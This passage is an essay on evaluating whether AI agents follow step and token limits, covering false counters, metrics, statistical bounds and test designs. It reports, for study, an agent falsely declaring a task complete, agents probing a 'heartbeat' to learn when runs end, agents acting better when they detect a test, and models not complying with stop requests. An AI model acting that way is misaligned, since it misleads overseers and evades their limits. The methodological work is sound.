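A false counter separates the agent's own count from the displayed one only if the agent has another way to know how much it has used. The coding agent can count the tool calls in its history, but if the harness replaces old history with a summary, the counter may be the only record left. Any agent that takes account of the limit must then rely on the counter, and both kinds of agent would submit at step 23.

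Even with the full history available, an agent that submits at step 23 may be unable to count its steps, or it may be able to count them but trust the display more. The test without a counter distinguishes these cases. If the agent submits at step 45 with no counter and at step 23 with the false one, it can evidently count but gives the display priority.

No published test appears to give an agent a false step or budget counter and measure when it stops. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) puts misleading timestamps into prompts, but asks models to judge how long a dialogue lasted. *ChronoState* (2026) supplies elapsed time through a hidden numerical input and changes the number to see whether the model uses it. This is the right kind of manipulation, but the model chooses between time-dependent actions instead of deciding when to end a run.

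Examples of different formats are easier to find. The tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows the agent how many calls to each tool it has used and how many remain. In one version of their web-search experiment, Wu and colleagues had the models work out how many searches remained. The prompt contains the same information in both formats, so a model that keeps to the budget only when it sees the remaining number depends on that display.

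### Does obeying an accurate gauge count?

If the agent submits at step 45 with a correct counter and at step 23 with the fast one, there is a good case that it has learned the rule. A driver who refuels when the gauge is low has learned not to run out of petrol, even without being able to sense what is in the tank. The counter is the agent's source of information about its limit, and it is probably more reliable than a model's own tally over a long history. An agent that overrode a correct counter whenever its own count disagreed could easily make more mistakes.

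The opposing argument is that the counter is a proxy, a cue that coincided with the rule in training. If the display froze at step 12, the agent would run past the limit.

The agent has learned to submit before the displayed step count reaches the limit, which is enough if the harness guarantees that the count is correct. It hasn't learned to stay within fifty steps without relying on that display, so a team that changes harnesses should know that the agent depends on it.

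A test should also check whether the agent responds to what the counter means. An agent that submits at 18 of 20, at 90 of 100 and at "10% left" is responding to the remaining allowance. An agent that has only learned to submit when it sees a number in the forties would also pass in training, but it would submit at step 45 of 100 and keep going past step 20 of 20.

### Published tests without enforcement

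Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested small reasoning models without the cap on answer length used in training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a cap of about 4,000 tokens per answer, then allowed up to 64,000 in testing. On competition problems, the trained model averaged 4,970 tokens and the original model 27,320. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original, but with a limit of 64,000 it was 30.2 points less accurate.

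The training cap still affected the model's output after it was removed. But the prompt had never mentioned the cap, so the model learned something closer to a habit of writing to a certain length than a rule for stopping at a stated limit. Doubling the training cap raised the average length by 25% for Qwen, and by 81% and 95% for two other small models.

Making the model continue didn't restore its lost accuracy, even though the loss looks like the result of premature stopping. Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted the model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it carry on, up to four times. This added about 2,600 tokens per problem but didn't change its accuracy on the competition problems at the 64,000-token limit. Training had apparently changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped. Before calling a stop premature, an experimenter should therefore resume the run from that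 point and check whether the extra work helps.

The closest published test for agents with tools is in *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026). The agents had to process millions of records, such as product listings, within ten hours and five million tokens, and could check both budgets at any time. In 21 of 60 runs, the harness stopped the agent at the token budget, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file.

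The researchers then repeated those 21 runs with the budget still stated but not enforced. Some results improved greatly. In detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper doesn't report how far the agents overran, or whether any stopped near the budget by themselves. The prompt still told the agents that the harness would stop the run. The repeats covered only runs that had already hit the budget, so they couldn't give an overall overrun rate.

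### What to measure

Let s be the step at which the agent submits and s* the latest step at which the rule allows it to. For a limit, s* is the limit itself, and for a completion condition it is the step at which the work is done. Four measures cover most of what a test can show:

- The overrun rate is the share of runs with s > s*, including runs that only the safety stop ended.
- The premature-stop rate is the share of runs in which the agent submits unfinished work although it had room to improve it.
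- The size of an overrun is (s − s*)/s*. Submitting at step 55 with a limit of 50 is an overrun of 10%. If the safety stop ended the run, this figure is only a minimum.
- The slope is the same measure as in *AgentTime*, with the stated limit in place of the requested time. It is 1 if the agent's use rises in proportion to the limit and 0 if the agent ignores the limit.

An agent that hasn't learned the rule can still do well on any one of these measures. The table shows four invented agents working on the 150-step bug with limits of 20, 50 and 100. A stop counts as premature if the agent leaves more than a fifth of its limit unused.

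| Submits at steps | Overrun rate | Premature-stop rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 45, 90 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 24, 60, 120 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The agent that always submits at step 15 has a perfect overrun rate, and the one that always exceeds its limit by 20% has a perfect slope. Any agent can also reduce its overruns by stopping a little earlier on every task, but it will then stop prematurely more often. So comparing two agents on overruns alone may only show which is more cautious.

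This happens with real agents too. In one of Sonthalia and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of records, saw the first 49, concluded that there were no others and declared the task complete. It had about 4.95 million of its five million tokens left, so the overrun rate does not count this run as a failure.

*EcoAgent-Bench*, the benchmark with priced research tools, guards against this problem by scoring two groups of tasks separately. Wu and colleagues' scripted agent, which always paid for the expensive tool, succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but on only 12.2% of those where saving money was the right choice. The benchmark's "economic consistency" score is the lower of the two group results, so an agent can't earn a high score with a one-sided policy. A stopping test could likewise score tasks where the agent should stop separately from tasks where it should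 continue, and report the lower result.

Measuring the slope requires at least two limits. Zavidnyi and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model that it had a reasoning budget of either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, but allowed it 64,000 in both cases. Its average length fell from 27,300 tokens without the message to 23,400 with it, and was the same for both budgets. An experimenter who had tried only one budget could have concluded that the model was responding to the number, when only the mention of a budget had an effect.

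The test also needs tasks on which the limit changes when an ideal agent would stop. If a bug takes 10 steps to fix, an ideal agent submits at step 10 whether the limit is 20 or 100, so its slope is 0. The estimate should also compare runs of the same task, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent completes n runs without an overrun. If its true overrun rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

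$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without an overrun, the overrun rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a company that starts 10,000 runs a day would see about 100 overruns daily. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without an overrun. If one of the 300 runs overruns, the upper bound is about 1.6% instead of 1%.

The formula fails if the runs aren't independent. A team might get its 300 runs by testing 30 bugs ten times each. If one kind of bug reliably causes overruns, ten runs on the same bug provide little more information than one. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

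$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of runs per bug and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same bug. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, 300 runs are worth about 107, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%. With ρ = 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is about 10%.

*ShutdownMod*, which inserted stop requests into recorded work, shows how much correlation between trials can matter. On the sessions from real developers, four of the seven models gave no non-compliant reply in about 3,000 trials each. If those trials were independent, the upper bound on each model's rate of non-compliant replies would be 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions, with about 60 trials per session. Without an assumption about how correlated the trials within a session are, the data show only that at most about 6% of similar sessions would produce any non-compliant reply in about 60 trials.

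Biyani and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole tasks. They drew 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, kept all the trials from each, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the rates as the confidence interval. If there were no events, every resample gives a rate of zero. Biyani and colleagues warn that the interval can then shrink to zero without showing that the risk is zero. The 3/n bound, with n as the number of tasks, is more useful in that case.

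Comparing conditions also requires repeated runs. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested a harness with step limits of 25, 50 and 150, and also varied its limit on output tokens. At the standard setting of 50 steps, one model solved 21 of 30 problems in the first run and 27 in each of two reruns. The first run alone would have made the standard setting look worse than the alternatives. The paper attributes most of the apparent effect to variation between runs, although the reruns also used different servers.

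### Four kinds of test

Live runs are the most direct test, because the agent does its own work and its choices affect what happens next, but they are slow. The duration tests in *AgentTime* took 3,442 attempts and about 1,700 agent-hours, yet each agent had only one run for each combination of task and requested duration. Two long runs on the same bug may also differ so much by step 40 that the experimenter can't attribute a difference in stopping to the counter.

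Replaying a recorded run solves that problem. The experimenter can copy a run up to step 40, change only the counter, and sample the next action hundreds of times. Replay also makes it easy to test states past the cap. Lin and colleagues used replay in *BAGEN* because asking agents to estimate their costs during a live run would itself have used tokens.

A replay usually captures only the next response, so an agent that would have submitted two steps later looks the same as one that would never have submitted. The recording may also come from a different model, whose way of working can make the situation unfamiliar to the agent being tested. If the test involves a false counter, the experimenter must also change every earlier reading in the history. Otherwise, the counter jumps in one step, for example from 22 to 46, and the agent may react to the jump.

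Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural measurements can't show whether a model represents the cap or has simply shifted towards shorter outputs. Combining probes with interventions, such as editing the coding agent's internal step count as described earlier, could help to distinguish between these possibilities. The probe must be tested on episodes it wasn't trained on, so Allchin kept each episode entirely within either the training data or the test data to prevent the probe from succeeding by recognising it. Probing and intervening require access to the model's weights. A negative result also wouldn't show that the agent lacks the rule, since the agent may keep its count in written text or in a form the probe can't detect.

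Retraining is the best way to find out what training caused. The team could train one copy of the agent with a cap of 50 steps, another with a cap of 100, and a third with stated caps that vary between runs. If the first two settle at around 40 and 80 steps whatever limit the prompt states, they learned a habitual length from their caps. The third copy shows whether the agent can learn to follow a stated limit when training rewards it for doing so.

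Zavidnyi and colleagues used this approach to find out which part of training shortened the outputs. They trained Qwen with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and changed how training treated outputs that hit it:

| Treatment of unfinished outputs | Accuracy compared with the original model, limit of 8,000 | Limit of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Left out of the loss | +29.2 points | −19.1 points |
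| Growing penalty near the cap | +35.0 points | −28.8 points |
| Model prompted to answer after the cut-off | −2.2 points | −1.6 points |

Leaving unfinished outputs out of the loss hardly reduced the damage at 64,000 tokens, which suggests much of the effect comes from which outputs training rewards. Letting the model answer after the cut-off nearly removed the damage, but it also nearly removed the benefit at the training cap.

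Another comparison used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Training on solutions that naturally ended within 4,000 tokens did not lower accuracy at the 64,000-token limit. Training on longer solutions that the researchers had cut off at 4,000 tokens and given a correct answer lowered it by 38.4 points. The cut-offs seem to matter more than the short length of the examples, although the two sets of problems probably also differed in difficulty.

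Most of these variants had only one training run. Retraining also produces a different agent, so it can show what a kind of training tends to teach but not what the agent already in use has learned.

### What can spoil the result

A test without enforcement may still contain a limit the experimenter has overlooked, such as a full context window, a provider's maximum output length or a timeout on the machine. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained one model with a stated budget of 4,000 tokens, and its average output fell from 5,600 tokens to 2,500 when the test prompt repeated that budget. They describe a shared limit of 64,000 tokens for this test, but also write that models trained this way were cut off at the stated budget. If that cutoff applied during testing, it accounts for part of the drop. Logs should record whether the model or a limit ended each run, so that such cases can be identified.

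The agent may also discover for itself whether the limit is enforced. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Even an agent that doesn't investigate can see at step 51 that the run has continued past a limit that should have ended it. The agent's behavior up to the limit is therefore the cleanest evidence, because its later behavior may partly reflect having reason to think that nobody enforces the limit.

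Agents that recognise a test may behave better than usual, and the manipulation itself can reveal the test. In *ShutdownMod*, adding the stop request to the developer sessions raised their average rating for looking like an evaluation from 0.43 to 0.79. A counter that contradicts the history could look just as suspicious. Truthful changes avoid this problem because they contain nothing false for the agent to detect. For example, a harness can impose a real limit of 20, inform the agent of it, and record whether the agent submits in time.

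Reminders and other features of the harness can also make an agent stop when it should, so the team should repeat the tests with the same model in a plainer harness. The hosting service can also affect stopping. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 20 of GPT-6 Astra's timed runs through another provider and changed nothing else, the number that ended on time fell from 12 to 7.

The limit must also be worded carefully, because "You have 50 steps" could set a maximum or suggest an amount to use. An agent that fixes a bug in 10 steps and submits immediately is right only under the first reading. Training can also favour one reading. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, *Timely Machine* rewards models for using their whole time budget, which would teach them to treat a limit as a target. An experimenter can test both readings by giving an agent the same bug under two instructions,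 "use at most 50 steps, and submit as soon as the bug is fixed" and "keep improving the patch until step 50". An agent that submits at step 10 under the first instruction and close to step 50 under the second is following the instruction, not just reacting to the number.
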